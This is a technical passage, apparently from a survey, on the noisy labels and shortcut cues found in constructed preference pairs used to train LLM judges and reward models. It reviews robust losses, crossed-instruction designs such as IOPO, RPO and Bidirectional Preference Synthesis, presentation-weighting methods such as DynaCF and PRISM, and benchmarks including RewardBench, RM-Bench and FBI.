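Label smoothing softens the wrong labels but shrinks the model's confidence a second time. On average, rDPO gives the same push as the standard loss would with clean labels, but individual labels push harder, so training can vary more from batch to batch. The last loss gives a push of only 0.12 when a label contradicts a confident model. This is useful if the label is wrong, but the push is just as small when the label is correct and the model is mistaken.

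Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm with their loss, but the proof assumes that people agree unanimously on every pair before any labels are flipped. If people are split 70 to 30, the labels are clean and the developer sets the assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, the model learns an 83% preference instead of 70%, because the loss treats some of the real disagreement as label error.

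Most tests of these losses train policies, so they are indirect evidence about judges. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Label smoothing and rDPO slowed the resulting decline in performance but didn't stop it. The paper's own method, which limits the influence of a few extreme pairs and of updates that contradict what the model has learned, did best at every flip rate.

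*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) compared its method, Dr. DPO, with label smoothing at rates of added label flips up to 40%. As the rate rose from zero to 40%, accuracy on preference pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8% for Dr. DPO and from 63.5% to 55.3% for label smoothing. Dr. DPO's lead grew only from 2.7 to 3.5 points, so most of its lead at 40% wasn't due to better handling of the added noise.

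Labels can be mostly right on one kind of question and mostly wrong on another, so Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate $\varepsilon$ for each pair, using features such as length, instead of one rate for all pairs. If the estimate for a pair exceeds one half, training favours the answer labelled worse. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI feedback, they flipped 40% of the labels according to the features. Accuracy was then 51.9% with standard DPO, 53.9% with label smoothing, 47.7% with rDPO and 70.8% with separate estimates.

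The test favoured the method because the labels were flipped using the kind of formula the method tries to estimate. The method also needed a warm-up that first trained the flip estimates on what the policy had learned early on. With 20% of the HH_Golden labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with a warm-up and 77% to 85% without one. If the policy has already learned to prefer long answers, its early preferences are a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

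### Weighting, dropping or reversing doubtful pairs

Developers can also act on individual pairs if they have an estimate of each label's reliability. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs in which a reward model saw little difference between the answers. This did not help with random flips, which affect clear and close pairs alike. For the two kinds of noise that were more common in close pairs, a threshold of 0.8 gave consistent gains even though it removed more than half the data. A threshold of 0.99 removed too much and made results worse. Stronger regularisation, which holds the policy closer to its starting point, generally did not help.

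Afzali and colleagues found that weighting pairs worked better than dropping the less confident ones. Their small labelling models matched the human choice on only 63% to 69% of pairs. In six comparisons, policies trained with the weights described earlier beat their starting models 72.3% of the time on average, compared with 68.5% for policies trained on the most confident 30% of pairs. The best cut-off for dropping pairs varied between datasets, and weighting avoids having to choose one.

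With Alibaba's Qwen models, the original formula, which lets a pair's weight fall to zero, averaged 72.7%, against 69.4% for an alternative that never gave a pair less than half weight. Adding the weighting to rDPO also raised the average, from 55.5% to 62.7% for one family of models and from 74.6% to 77.3% for another.

Reversing some doubtful labels can improve training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference significantly lowered a reward model's accuracy on the test set, and that reversing their labels improved it. Label smoothing also helped. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed the labels that conflicted with the model's scores, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. DPO policies trained on the revised labels improved more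 than those trained on the originals.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) learns a reliability weight between 0 and 1 for each pair while it trains the policy. The policy's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of standard DPO trained on clean labels. The higher win rate suggests that the method does more than undo the added flips, perhaps by discounting errors already in the data.

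The same paper proves that, with one label per pair, finding every flipped label requires score gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. This limit applies directly to constructed labels. In a large enough set, people will occasionally prefer the answer that usually loses, and one label isn't enough to tell whether that happened or the label is wrong.

Constructed labels also don't include a measure of confidence. Each pair could be weighted by the share of the 15 judgements that match its label, which takes no extra computation and is better than treating one match and 15 matches alike. But those judgements come from the judge being trained, so pairs it doesn't understand would get low weight, and wrong labels it agrees with would get high weight.

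Reading a few pairs from each kind of question is probably the easiest protection against errors concentrated in one kind. If 80% of the labels on simple questions are wrong, a random sample of 20 of them will contain a majority of wrong labels more than 99% of the time. The readers should choose an answer before they see the label. When Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and then presented the rejected one as their choice, they noticed the switch in only 9% of 200 trials, and many went on to justify the answer they had rejected.

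## Cues that reveal the label without any judgement of quality

A judge can learn the wrong lesson even when every training label is right. The two answers in a constructed pair come from different processes, such as a plain request and an altered one, or a large model and a small one. Any trace the process leaves in the text predicts the label. If the judge can spot the trace more easily than it can assess the answers, training rewards it for taking that shortcut.

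Once a reward model can separate chosen from rejected answers by a shortcut, the loss provides little training signal for anything else. At the start of training, the score gap between the two answers is zero, and the gradient on that gap has a magnitude of 0.5 for each pair. Suppose every chosen answer is a numbered list and no rejected answer is. The model can open a gap of 3 from the numbering alone, which reduces the gradient to 0.05 and leaves only a tenth of the original signal to teach the model about content.

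Exceptions limit how much a judge relies on a cue. If numbering marks the chosen answer in only 90% of pairs, a model that relies on it settles at a score gap of about 2.2. At that gap, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.1 for each pair that fits the rule and 0.9 for each exception. Human comparisons include exceptions because people sometimes prefer the plainer or shorter answer. A construction applies one procedure to every instruction, so it may produce none. Held-out pairs from the same construction won't reveal that the judge relies on the cue, just as they won't reveal wrong labels.

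### What each construction leaves behind

| Construction | Cue in the pairs | Case where the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Altered instruction | The rejected answer is on a neighbouring topic | Both answers are on topic and one is false |
| Prompt for a bad answer | The rejected answer is childish, rude or absurd | Both answers are polite and one gives bad advice |
| Error insertion | One sentence fits badly with its surroundings | The answer is wrong throughout but reads smoothly |
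| Larger model over smaller | The chosen answer is longer, tidier or in the larger model's usual phrasing | The short, plain answer is better |

Topic mismatch is the mildest of these cues, since an answer on the wrong topic really is worse. But a judge that checks only the topic would accept three invented causes of the French Revolution.

RLCD matches the wording of its two prompts to avoid accidental differences between them, but the model can still exaggerate the flaw it is asked to show. A judge trained on such pairs can learn to reject whatever sounds silly, which gives it no practice at judging a polished answer that is wrong.

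Error insertion removes differences in length and layout, so a judge can easily find the sentence where the two copies differ and guess which version was edited. The original sentence usually reads more naturally, because a model or a person wrote it in the ordinary way. A judge that learns to reject the less natural sentence will struggle with a model's real mistakes, which also read naturally.

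When the larger model's answer is labelled as better, length is the obvious cue. When filtering by length, ALMoST deliberately kept some pairs whose chosen answer was shorter. The larger model's habitual openings and headings are harder to list and remove.

### Hiding the instruction, counting characters, changing the surface

A developer can check whether the answers alone reveal the label by showing the judge both answers without the instruction. On altered-instruction pairs, where both answers are competent, the judge should score about 50%. With 1,000 pairs, chance gives roughly 47% to 53%, so a score of 60% would mean that something in the answers reveals the label. Training a new model on only the answers is a stricter test, because the new model can find a cue that the judge does not use.

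A high score is harder to interpret for the other constructions, because a response can be recognisably bad without the instruction. A false date is wrong whatever the question was, and "The king was bad" is a poor answer to almost any question. A judge that scores 90% on such pairs with the instruction hidden may be judging quality rather than relying on a cue. No one seems to have published a result of this test for a judge trained on constructed pairs.

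A length-only baseline, which always picks the longer answer, takes even less work. The developer counts how often its choice matches the label. Kim and colleagues ran this baseline on ALMoST's test set, but running it on the training pairs matters more, because if it matches 85% of the labels there, a judge can also reach 85% just by picking the longer answer. The developer can then split the test pairs by whether the better answer is the longer one. This can reveal a gap that the average hides, since a judge that scores 95% on one half and 45% on the other still averages 70%.

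RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, makes this kind of split for style. In its Easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate presentation, and in its Hard pairs the wrong answer does. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on human-labelled pairs, and it got 91.3% of the Easy pairs right but only 41.3% of the Hard ones. Guessing gives 50%, so on the Hard pairs the model preferred the elaborate wrong answer more often than not, which suggests that human labels don't protect a reward model from shortcuts.

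The developer can also remove the headings and bullets from the chosen answer, shorten its repetitions, and show it to the judge again beside the same rejected answer. If the verdict changes, the judge was relying on presentation. This test works with any method of constructing pairs, provided the edit doesn't change the content.

### Crossing two answers with two instructions

The most demanding test gives the judge the same two answers under two instructions that call for opposite verdicts. For example, if one answer lists the causes of the French Revolution and the other lists its consequences, the first should win when the instruction asks for causes and the second when it asks for consequences. A judge that ignores the instruction picks the same answer both times, so it scores 50% on single verdicts but never gets both right. A judge that flips a coin gets both right a quarter of the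 time. Reports should therefore give the share of pairs with two correct verdicts.

A little algebra shows which cues a crossed design removes. Split a reward model's score into a part $f$ that measures how well the answer fits the instruction, a part $a$ that depends on the answer alone (its length, say, or its author's style), and a part $b$ that depends on the instruction alone:

$$r(x, y) = f(x, y) + a(y) + b(x)$$

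In an ordinary preference pair both answers share one instruction, so $b$ cancels and $a$ does not. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, trained policies on a design in which both cancel. They write two instructions $x_1$ and $x_2$ that differ in a few requirements, with matching answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and compare the matched combinations with the mismatched ones:

$$\big[r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2)\big] - \big[r(x_1,y_2) + r(x_2,y_1)\big]$$

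Each answer and each instruction appears once on either side of the minus sign, so only $f$ remains. A model that scores answers only by length gets a difference of zero and a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing, however long it trains. Zhang and colleagues introduced the design to make models attend to small differences between instructions, and the cancellation is a by-product.

On IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy trained with the joint comparison scored 59.9%, compared with 52.7% after ordinary DPO. Gains on the three other benchmarks were between 0.7 and 3.0 points. Feeding the crossed pairs to ordinary DPO as two pairs with opposite winners raised some scores and lowered others, but the joint comparison still scored higher. The joint comparison needs about twice the memory of DPO, and training took 34 hours instead of 26.

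*Suri* (2024), a study of long-form writing, keeps the answer fixed and changes only the instruction, because people find it hard to compare long texts. Its training method makes one good text more probable under the correct instruction than under a corrupted one. The text can't reveal the label, since it is the same on both sides. If a developer trained a reward model this way, however, the $b$ part would no longer cancel, and the model might learn to give lower scores to instructions that look corrupted.

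Crossing leaves one cue in place, the number of words an answer shares with the instruction. A judge that relies on this count passes the crossed test on causes and consequences, because its verdict changes with the instruction. Detecting such a judge requires two answers on the same topic, one of them false, which error insertion provides.

A crossed pair also needs a plausible instruction under which the worse answer becomes the better one. Altered-instruction pairs already include one, so a developer could make the reverse pair with little work beyond checking that the normal answer fails the altered request. Changing the question can sometimes make an inserted error correct. For example, if the wrong answer is only "17:15", it becomes right when the train leaves at 14:25 instead of 14:35. There is usually no such instruction for answers that are bad in general or that merely come from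 a weaker model.

### Reversing the requirements an answer failed

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RPO, a method that rewrites the instruction to fit an existing answer. RPO reverses every requirement that the answer failed, so the answer becomes a perfect response to the new instruction. For example, if the instruction requires fewer than 200 words and the answer has 300, the new instruction requires at least 200.

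Reversal was meant to correct the labels. When an instruction has six requirements, the answer that meets more of them may still fail one that the other answer meets, and training on that pair then teaches the model not to meet that requirement. With five answers sampled per query, ordinary selection gave a chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one on every requirement for only 63% of queries. Reversal does so for every query, provided GPT-4o-mini has checked the requirements correctly.

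In RPO, Huang and colleagues also build two pairs from any two answers that differ on some requirement. They rewrite the instruction for each pair so that each answer is the better one in one of the pairs. The length or style of an answer therefore can't predict which one is better.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with RPO averaged 67.1 on SysBench, a test of following standing instructions through a conversation, compared with 62.5 after DPO. On a second benchmark, Multi-IF, RPO scored 69.2 and DPO 66.7. A third method, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, scored 68.8 on Multi-IF, only 0.4 points below RPO. Some requirements have no usable opposite, and reversing others produces a request that nobody would make.

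### Bidirectional Preference Synthesis

Wang, Lu and colleagues used both a crossed test and a crossed training set in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (October 2026). They trained a policy rather than a judge, using ordinary DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model, so the results are indirect evidence about judges. But they measured how the trained model ranks two given answers, which is close to a judge's task.

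Their material is answers that fail the instruction and would suit a slightly different one. In one example, the user asks which country has the world's largest clock, and wants the reply in Ukrainian with several fixed phrases. The model names the largest country instead. Building the pairs takes four steps:

1. The model answers 2,000 instructions three times each. Of the 6,000 answers, 3,420 meet some of the requirements but not all, and 2,428 meet at least half.
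2. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a hint about what went wrong, and the original model tries again. If the second attempt meets every requirement, it becomes the chosen answer and the failed attempt the rejected one. This gives 1,443 forward pairs.
3. For failed answers that are coherent, complete and true, Gemini writes a new instruction that the failed answer satisfies. In the example, the new instruction asks for the largest country by area.
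4. Gemini checks that the new instruction reads like a normal request, that the failed answer satisfies it, that the corrected answer is clearly worse under it, and that it doesn't ask for a copy of the failed answer. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed (89.2%) and became reverse pairs.

The 316 candidates were already a narrow selection, about 13% of the answers that met at least half of the requirements.

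In the forward pairs, every chosen answer is a second attempt written with a hint, and every rejected answer is a first attempt. This difference leaves a trace that a judge could use to pick the chosen answer without assessing quality. The reverse pairs use the same answers with the labels swapped.

Wang and colleagues held out for testing 146 pairs from the same pipeline, each with both instructions. They scored each answer by how much training had raised or lowered its probability per token, relative to the starting model.

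| Training pairs | Right under the original instruction | Right under the second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,443 forward pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs, 282 of them duplicated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs and 282 pairs with mechanically reversed requirements | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Forward pairs and the 282 reverse pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% |

The 6.8% baseline was measured on the policy after DPO on the forward pairs alone. The measure divides a policy's probability for each answer by the untrained Qwen model's, so the untrained model would score 1 on every answer and have no ranking. The figure shows how one-directional training changed the model's preferences, not how often the model wrote a wrong answer.

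A model that ignored the instruction when ranking answers would be right under one instruction whenever it was wrong under the other, so its accuracies in the two columns would add up to 100. After forward training they add up to 106, which means the policy had learned a great deal about which kind of answer wins and almost nothing from the instruction. With the reverse pairs they add up to 162, out of a possible 200.

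The duplicated pairs rule out extra training data as the explanation. In the third row, which follows the idea of RPO, mechanically reversing the failed requirements produces part of the effect. Writing an instruction to match the answer produces about twice as much. The result held when Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds (8.0% against 65.5% on average) and when another model, Kimi-K2.6, built and checked the test pairs (9.3% against 61.6%).

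The reversal is far from complete. Under the second instruction, the average margin in favour of the right answer rose from −0.349 to only 0.011. Under the original instruction, it fell from 0.540 to 0.292. In the mixed training set, the corrected answer is still the preferred one in 84% of pairs, and a run with a higher proportion of reverse pairs lowered the policy's score on IFBench, another test of checkable requirements. A judge doesn't have to write answers, so an even split might harm it less, but nobody seems to have tried one.

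Accuracy depended heavily on how the two answers differed. Where they differed mainly in format or structure, forward training left the policy right on only 2.2% of 91 pairs under the second instruction. Where they differed in content, as the clock and country answers do, it was right on 6 of 10. Ten pairs are too few to rely on, but the direction makes sense, since a model has to consult the instruction when the mismatch is in topic but not when it is in layout. A separate experiment on function calls, where a model fills in the arguments of a software command, is consistent with this. The two calls differed only in their argument values, and forward training alone was right 75.9% of the time under the second request. Adding reverse pairs raised this to 82.4%.

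Forward training also made the policy wordy. Its average answer on IFBench grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 with the reverse pairs. The paper suggests that the policy was writing more to cover more requirements.

The human audit covered 200 held-out pairs, half built with Gemini and half with Kimi. Three people judged each pair, seeing only the second instruction and the two answers in random order. The majority picked the intended answer in 99% of pairs. They found the second instruction natural in 91% of cases and found that it gave away the answer in 0.5%. Overall, 83% of pairs passed every check, including 99% of the Gemini pairs and 67% of the Kimi pairs. The audit did not cover the original instructions or the 282 reverse pairs used in training. The 99% rate of picking the intended answer is well above the 73% that Chang and colleagues found for customer-service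 conversations, probably because anyone can check whether an answer has three bullets.

### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on presentation

Reward-model researchers have mostly tried to reduce shortcuts by changing the loss. DynaCF (Liu et al., June 2026) builds the surface-edit test into training. Before training, a program makes several edited versions of each chosen answer by removing headings and bullets, cutting repetition, or replacing confident phrases with neutral ones. It keeps an edit only if enough of the original wording remains (55% for chat, 75% for code, 85% for mathematics) and, in mathematics and code, only if every number remains too.

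During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions against the same rejected answer. Let $m$ be the original score gap, $m_k$ the gap after edit $k$, $K$ the number of edits, and $F_k$ equal to 1 if the edit makes the rejected answer win and 0 otherwise. The pair's sensitivity $s$ and its weight $w$ in the loss are

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(|m - m_k| + \mu F_k\big), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

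where $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. Suppose the gap is 1.5, falls to 1.1 when the bullets go, and to 0.8 when the text is shorter. The average shift is 0.55, so the pair counts for 0.45 of its normal weight. Any pair with an average shift of 0.9 or more gets the minimum of 0.1.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, standard loss | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
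| 4B model, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 8B model, standard loss | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| 8B model, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The gains on RewardBench were smaller, from 83.2% to 85.5% for the 4B model and from 86.9% to 87.5% for the 8B model. On the Hard pairs the smaller model improved only to chance, and the gap between Easy and Hard was still 41 points, so the method removes some but not most of the reliance on presentation.

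When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the Hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with the standard loss. An untrained reward model hasn't yet acquired its shortcuts, so its reactions to the edits are little help in predicting which pairs will cause trouble. Training on the edited answers as additional pairs also gave worse results than using them only to set weights. Crome did gain from training on edited answers, but most of its edits change quality, whereas DynaCF's are meant to preserve it.

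All of these results come from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled set, and it is doubtful that the method would help with constructed pairs. It edits only the chosen answer, but overacted faults and edit traces are in the rejected one. It also shifts weight from pairs that depend on presentation to pairs that don't. If nearly every pair in a constructed set carries the same cue, nearly every pair gets the minimum weight, which slows training without changing the direction of the updates.

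### Penalising scores that follow length or tone

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, name the shortcuts in advance. Their method, PRISM, measures each answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and has GPT-4o rate qualities such as flattery and tone from 0 to 10. The loss then has two additions to the standard one:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - \lambda_1 S) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \phi_j)^2$$

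Here $\Delta$ is the score gap, $\phi_j$ is the $j$-th measured feature, and $S$ is the similarity of the two answers in those features, from 0 to 1. Subtracting $S$ puts more training pressure on pairs whose answers look alike on the surface and can be told apart only by their content. The sum penalises any correlation between the scores and a feature within a training batch.

At the settings Ye and colleagues used, the subtraction has little effect. With a score gap of 1, two answers that look identical and $\lambda_1$ at its peak of 0.1, the gradient on the scores rises only from 0.27 to 0.29. The correlation penalty is probably more important. The GPT-4o ratings also include helpfulness and creativity, and penalizing a reward model for following helpfulness could discourage it from rewarding what it is meant to reward.

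PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model and 87.0% for the best rival. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best rival, which had different training data. PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, whereas the standard model's correlated strongly with length. Yet PRISM got only 46.9% of RM-Bench's Hard pairs right. Evidently, a model can have near-zero correlations across all answers and still prefer the better-presented answer within a pair. PRISM did not measure formatting.

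The training data combined eight existing sets, with almost 800,000 pairs in total. GPT-4 labelled at least 45% of the pairs, and people labelled much of the rest.

### Which remedies used constructed pairs

| Method | Model trained | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| IOPO, by Zhang and colleagues | Policy | Constructed: two instructions with an answer to each |
| *Suri* | Policy | Constructed: one answer with a correct and a corrupted instruction |
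| RPO, by Huang and colleagues | Policy | Constructed, after a model has checked each requirement |
| Bidirectional Preference Synthesis, by Wang and colleagues | Policy | Constructed, after programs and a model have checked them |
| DynaCF, by Liu and colleagues | Reward model | Human labels |
| PRISM, by Ye and colleagues | Reward model | Human and GPT-4 labels |

The methods that use constructed pairs train policies, and those that train reward models use other labels. Crome comes closest to combining the two, because it trains a reward model on edited answers mixed into an existing set. Building a crossed set for judges would take little new work where an altered instruction already exists.

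For pairs ranked by model size, where crossing rarely works, a developer can weaken the cues by choosing which pairs to keep. If the chosen answer is longer in 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, randomly dropping 4,000 of those 7,000 leaves 3,000 pairs where it is longer and 3,000 where it is not, so length no longer predicts the label. The developer loses 40% of the data, and the other cues from the larger model's style remain.

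Having each model supply both better and worse answers deals with style more directly. In a ranking of five setups like ALMoST's, the third setup wins two of its four pairings and loses the other two, so recognising its style alone doesn't reveal the label. The styles of the top and bottom setups still do, because the top one always wins and the bottom one always loses. Leaving out the pair that matches these two removes the worst case, but that pair's label is also the most likely to be right.

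## Quality differences that constructed pairs leave out

Dropping or balancing pairs can remove a cue, but it can't add a kind of difference that the pairs lack. A judge trained only on pairs whose worse answer is off-target never compares a full answer with a short one, or a confident guess with "I'm not sure". People who compare ordinary answers encounter both kinds of comparison, because nobody decided in advance how the answers would differ.

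The next table shows how well each of the four constructions covers ten kinds of quality difference. "Covered" means the pairs regularly contain the difference, and "partly" means they contain it occasionally or in a crude form. "Missed" means they almost never contain it, or the label often favors the worse answer. The "untested" marks are based only on how the pairs are constructed, since nobody seems to have measured the effect on a judge or reward model.

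| Difference | Altered instruction | Request for a bad answer | Error insertion | Larger model over smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | Covered: harder chat rose 25 points | Partly, untested | Partly: Crome's single-answer model trailed an earlier method on harder chat | Partly, untested |
| Factual accuracy | Missed, untested | Partly, untested | Covered: FactCC sorted real sentences with 74.2% accuracy | Partly, untested |
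| Reasoning errors | Partly: reasoning rose 2.5 points | Partly, untested | Covered: Crome raised reasoning from 85.9% to 94.4% | Partly, untested |
| Completeness | Partly, untested | Partly, untested | Covered: MetricX-24 caught missing text in 96.3% of cases | Partly, untested |
| Concision | Missed, untested | Missed unless the prompt asks for padding, untested | Partly, untested | Missed, untested |
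| Tone and taste | Missed: agreement on writing and role-play did not rise | Partly: people agreed with 90% of friendliness labels | Missed, untested | Missed, untested |
| Honest uncertainty | Missed, untested | Missed, untested | Partly, if the edit deletes a caveat, untested | Missed: ALMoST's filter drops "I don't know" |
| Harm against needless refusal | Partly: safety rose 22 points | Partly: RLCD's reward model matched 55.9% of human choices on harmlessness | Partly: Crome raised safety from 77.5% to 87.1% | Missed: ALMoST's reward model was weakest on harmlessness |
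| Long multi-step work | Missed, untested | Partly: whole conversations, but only for testing judges | Partly, untested | Missed, untested |
| Ties | Missed: every pair has a winner | Missed: every pair has a winner | Partly: Crome adds tied pairs | Missed: every pair has a winner |

More than half of the 40 cells are untested. Error insertion covers the most rows because a developer who can name a fault can usually add it to an answer.

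### Gains by category

The clearest evidence comes from the Self-Taught Evaluator, the judge that Wang and colleagues trained on altered-instruction pairs. They also trained a judge from the same Llama model, in the same way, on HelpSteer2's human-labelled pairs. The table gives both judges' accuracy on RewardBench.

| RewardBench category | Untrained model | Constructed pairs, round 1 | Constructed pairs, round 5 | Human-labelled pairs, round 1 | Human-labelled pairs, round 4 |
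|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 97.6 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 94.1 |
| Harder chat | 58.9 | 69.0 | 84.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 86.7 | 85.1 |
| Average of the four | 76.1 | 83.9 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 87.0 |

The untrained model's published score of 75.4 includes a fifth category of older human-labelled test sets, counted at half weight. The judges' scores leave that category out. Without it, the untrained model scores 76.1, so the gain from training is about 12 points, not 13.

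Harder chat and safety account for 97% of the gain. The reasoning score rose four points in the first round and then slipped, while the harder chat score kept rising for another four rounds. Performance on easy chat, where the untrained model was already almost perfect, got slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that their training data focused the judge on harder examples.

After one round, the judge trained on human-labelled pairs was much better at judging reasoning than the one trained on constructed pairs (86.7 against 82.6) and about the same at judging harder chat. HelpSteer2's annotators rated correctness separately, so its pairs include answers that are on topic but wrong, which altered-instruction pairs rarely do.

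The usual comparison gives 88.3 for the judge trained on constructed pairs and 85.6 for the one trained on human-labelled pairs, but the first had five rounds of training and the second had one. After one round each, the judge trained on human labels was ahead by 1.7 points. After four rounds each, it scored 87.0 and the judge trained on constructed pairs scored 87.7, a difference too small to mean much. A reward model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 overall and 90.7 on reasoning.

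Wang and colleagues found that mixing constructed pairs with human-labelled ones gave little improvement over human-labelled pairs alone, though a mixture should do better if each kind of data fills the other's gaps. They tried five proportions, training for one round. The mixtures scored between 83.3 and 85.8 overall, compared with 83.5 for constructed pairs alone and 85.6 for human-labelled pairs alone. Scores did not rise steadily with the share of either kind, and constructed-to-human ratios of 5:1 and 1:2 both gave 85.8. Adding general human preferences may therefore not be enough to fill the gaps in the constructed data.

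### The same construction with different questions

Wang and colleagues also trained one-round judges on four sources of pairs. Two used altered instructions, one for coding questions and one for reasoning questions.

| Training pairs | Source of the label | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness conversations from HH-RLHF | Human choice | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
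| GSM8K mathematics problems | Known answer | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| WildChat coding questions | Altered instruction | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| WildChat reasoning questions | Altered instruction | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

As expected, safety data raised safety scores most and mathematics data raised reasoning scores most. But every data source, including the mathematics problems, raised safety scores by at least ten points, so the judge must have learned something that doesn't depend on having seen harmful requests.

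Pairs built from coding questions raised the score on RewardBench's reasoning category by only 1.2 points, even though that category consists largely of correct code set against buggy code. An off-target answer to a coding question is presumably working code for a neighbouring task, so the judge can reject it without looking for a bug. The coding pairs also didn't improve the score on harder chat, while pairs built the same way from reasoning questions raised it by almost 12 points. A developer therefore can't tell what a construction covers without also looking at the instructions used to build the pairs.

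### Agreement with people

The gains on ordinary human judgements were smaller, about one point on MT-Bench and 5.5 points on HelpSteer2's validation pairs. The share of HelpSteer2 pairs that the judge got right in both answer orders rose less, from 56.5% to 60.6%.

The average gain on MT-Bench is small, but agreement changed more within some topics. It rose from about 74% to 82% on coding, and fell from 79% to 75% on role-play and from 70% to 68% on writing. This pattern fits a judge that has learned to check answers against instructions but nothing about style, though the differences are not reliable. Agreement on mathematics was 73.3% in the fourth round and 82.5% in the fifth, so a fall of two to four points could easily be chance.

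There may also be little room for improvement. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes on 70.4% of the writing pairs and 77% of the role-play pairs, about the same as the untrained Llama model. Zeng and colleagues cite a 63% agreement rate among MT-Bench's annotators, but this isn't directly comparable with the judge's figures because Wang and colleagues left out the pairs that people had called a tie.

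### Whether RewardBench flatters these judges

In RewardBench, 1,547 of the 2,985 pairs (52%) resemble one of the four constructions. These include the 984 buggy-code pairs and the 290 of 358 easy chat pairs that set a strong model against a weaker one. The rest are among the 456 harder chat pairs, of which Lambert and colleagues took 226 from the altered-instruction parts of LLMBar and 47 from the part where GPT-4 wrote unhelpful answers on request.

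The Self-Taught Evaluator improved most in harder chat, where about half of the pairs resemble its training data, so RewardBench overstates its ability to some extent. Wang and colleagues report no separate score for the LLMBar pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown. The resemblance can't explain the whole gain, because the judge trained on HelpSteer2's human-labelled pairs, which were not built from altered instructions, also gained 18 points in harder chat over four rounds.

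The safety gain looks more genuine. In 490 of the 740 safety pairs, the better answer is a refusal. In the other 250, the request only sounds dangerous and the better answer helps the user. A judge that always preferred the refusal would score 66%, close to the untrained model's 69.2%. To reach 91.5%, the trained judge must have got at least about three quarters of the 250 harmless requests right, even if it got all the others right. So it did not simply learn to favour refusals, although none of its training pairs were chosen to teach the difference between dangerous and harmless requests.

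Other evidence suggests that a high RewardBench score has become a weak guide to usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the first and second versions of the benchmark matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, and they suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version. Both findings concern reward models in general, whatever the source of their training pairs.

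### FBI: 22 ways to make an answer worse

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, used error insertion to test judges, not to train them. Their benchmark, FBI, starts with 500 prompts that GPT-4 Turbo answered. The same model then damaged the answers in 22 specified ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Long-form writing:** bad grammar or spelling, inconsistent tone, events out of order, vagueness.
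- **Facts:** a wrong name or number, a reversed claim, an added falsehood, a missing fact that the answer needed.
- **Instructions:** doing less than the user asked, doing more, ignoring the format, making unwarranted assumptions.
- **Reasoning:** a wrong sum, a wrong unit, a wrong formula, or a correct solution with the wrong final answer.

Graduate students read every damaged answer and kept it as an error only if it deserved a lower score, which left 1,884 worse answers. Another 516 answers had changes that should not affect the score, such as a paraphrase, and were used to catch judges that penalise any edit.

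On average, five widely used judge models missed the drop in quality more than half the time, even with the best prompts. They struggled with spelling and grammar as well as with subtler faults. Some judges correctly described the error in their explanation but still gave the damaged answer the same score as the original. Giving them a reference answer helped. These were mid-2024 models, so the miss rate is out of date, but the list of faults is still useful. It includes several faults in the coverage table that no training set in the studies described here deliberately targets, such as doing more than the user asked.

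### RM-Bench: both answers from one model

The chat pairs in RewardBench come from different models, so a reward model can sometimes succeed by recognising which answer came from the better model. In RM-Bench, the benchmark that separates good content from good presentation, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this by having GPT-4o write almost all of the answers, both better and worse. For mathematics and code, they sampled several attempts at each problem and paired one that passed an automatic check with one that failed. For chat, they pushed GPT-4o into adding a factual error to its own answer, and people checked that the original was right and the altered version was wrong. Fewer than 200 of the 519 chat prompts passed this check.

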